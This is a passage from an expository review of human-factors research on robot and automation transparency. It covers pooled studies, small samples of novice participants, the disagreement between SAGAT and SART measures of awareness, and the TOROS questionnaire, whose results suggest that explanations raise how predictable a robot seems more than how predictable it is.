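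People trusted the forecasts highly whether or not they saw the raw data, although based on the pooled average, seeing it should have raised trust a lot. It probably didn't because people have used weather forecasts for years and have already decided how far to trust them. Operators have no such history with an unfamiliar drone, so transparency might raise their trust in it more.

Short also saw signs that the raw data helped most when the forecast was less reliable. Designers could use this finding if it held generally, but earlier experiments produced conflicting results. Gegoff and colleagues found that transparency reduced the effect of low reliability on trust, while Kaltenbach and Dolgov, who used a simulated coffee factory, found that it strengthened the effect of reliability. Two other experiments that Short describes showed no interaction between reliability and transparency.

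To look for patterns, Rajabiyazdi grouped her ten studies by how many tasks people did at once, which gave groups of two, two and six. Grouping them by the skill required put eight studies in one group and one in each of the other two. A group of one study is too small to show whether transparency works differently for highly skilled operators.

### Who took part, and in what

More careful averaging can't overcome limits that the original experiments share. The studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review had between 10 and 176 participants, and 12 of the 17 used novices, typically students or local people who took part for money or course credit. Lyons had told readers to treat this kind of evidence with care.

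Testing novices could make transparency look better or worse than it is. Novices know little about the machine, so they may learn something new from each line on the screen. But they also haven't learned what to ignore, so a fuller display may slow them down more than it would an expert.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 20 people per display, as in the convoy experiments, the 95% interval around a measured effect extends about 0.6 standard deviations in each direction. If the measured effect is 0.5, the true effect could plausibly be anything from slight harm to a very large benefit.

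Nine of the 17 studies had a military setting, usually with drones or ground troops. There were two studies each on cars, civil defence and civil aviation, and one each on nuclear power and general robotics. This evidence applies fairly well to the search-and-rescue drone, but it is a narrow basis for a rule about robots in hospitals or homes, which the reviewers excluded because they were interested in safety-critical work.

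The pooled evidence is barely relevant to Lyons's model, which only Pokam Meguia's car display used. All 17 studies added information cumulatively, so no method of combining them can recover the separate effects of information about a machine's purpose, task, reasoning or surroundings. Rajabiyazdi's comparisons come closer because they isolate single additions, but each addition was still tested on top of what the simpler display already showed.

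### Testing awareness or asking about it

Experiments can also disagree because they measured different things under the same name. Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, using four different methods among them. The two best known are SAGAT (the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), in which researchers freeze the task and ask factual questions, and SART (the Situation Awareness Rating Technique), in which people rate their own awareness.

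One of the experiments used both SAGAT and SART in a task where people planned missions for a crewed helicopter working with drones. When the display added the agent's reasoning, predicted outcomes and uncertainty, SAGAT scores improved but SART ratings did not. If the researchers had used only one of these methods, their conclusion about whether transparency raises awareness would have depended on which one they chose.

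The methods probably disagree because people can't report gaps in their knowledge that they haven't noticed. A supervisor who missed that drone 3 changed course may feel fully informed. Rajabiyazdi cites an experiment by Adhikari and colleagues in which more disclosure made people perform worse, even though they reported understanding the machine better.

Freeze-and-ask tests are the better evidence for this reason, but they can favour fuller displays. If the question is "What outcome does the robot expect?", people who have just seen that outcome on the screen only have to remember it, while people with a sparser display have to infer it. A higher score then shows that people read the display, not that they would notice a robot heading for trouble its display had failed to predict. Questions about the robot's actual surroundings would be a fairer test.

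### A questionnaire for robot transparency

Most experimenters assume that a display with more information is more transparent to its user. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) developed TOROS, a questionnaire to measure how transparent a robot seems to people. Earlier researchers had often asked a single question, such as whether the robot was predictable.

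They began with 64 statements, 16 for each of four qualities:

- explainability (how well the robot explains itself)
- legibility (how easily people can read its behaviour)
- predictability (how easily they can tell what it will do next)
- meta-understanding (how well they grasp how it works overall)

Then 322 people looked at pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station and rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The pictures came in eight versions, one for each combination of high and low explainability, legibility and predictability.

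The researchers used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. They dropped statements that fitted no group or more than one, then dropped near-duplicates. This left 26 statements in three groups instead of the four they had expected. "Illegibility" has ten statements, such as "I am unsure what the robot does," "explainability" has seven, and "predictability" has nine.

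To check this structure, they showed 901 other people a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, behaving either transparently or not. The participants answered the questionnaire in English, German or Italian. Scores for the two videos differed by about two standard deviations, so the questionnaire easily distinguished transparent behavior from behavior that wasn't.

The three-part structure fitted the English and Italian answers acceptably but the German ones less well. On one common index of fit, where 0.90 is the usual minimum, English scored 0.93, Italian 0.94 and German 0.89. People answering in different languages also seemed to rate some of the statements differently, even when their overall impression was similar. Researchers could use TOROS to compare two displays within one language, but they should be cautious about comparing average scores across languages.

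A more serious problem is that, in the picture experiment, making the robot explain itself raised its predictability score more than making it more predictable did (partial eta squared of 0.12, compared with 0.07). Explanations also had the largest effect on the other two scores. People apparently feel they can predict what a robot will do once it has explained itself, whether or not they can.

Angelopoulos and colleagues support the TOROS questionnaire with the finding that more transparent robots also received higher ratings for trust and acceptance. That is reasonable evidence that TOROS measures something people care about. But an unhelpful explanation can also raise trust, as it did for the students who viewed the Fort Sill slides. TOROS can't distinguish helpful explanations from unhelpful ones, or detect overconfidence like that of the people who watched the R5 robot without its plan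 display.

The participants also only looked at pictures and videos and never worked with the robot. A simple extension would be to stop the Pepper video before the end and ask people what the robot will do next. If they gave the robot that explained itself a higher predictability score but guessed no better, the questionnaire would be measuring how well informed people feel.
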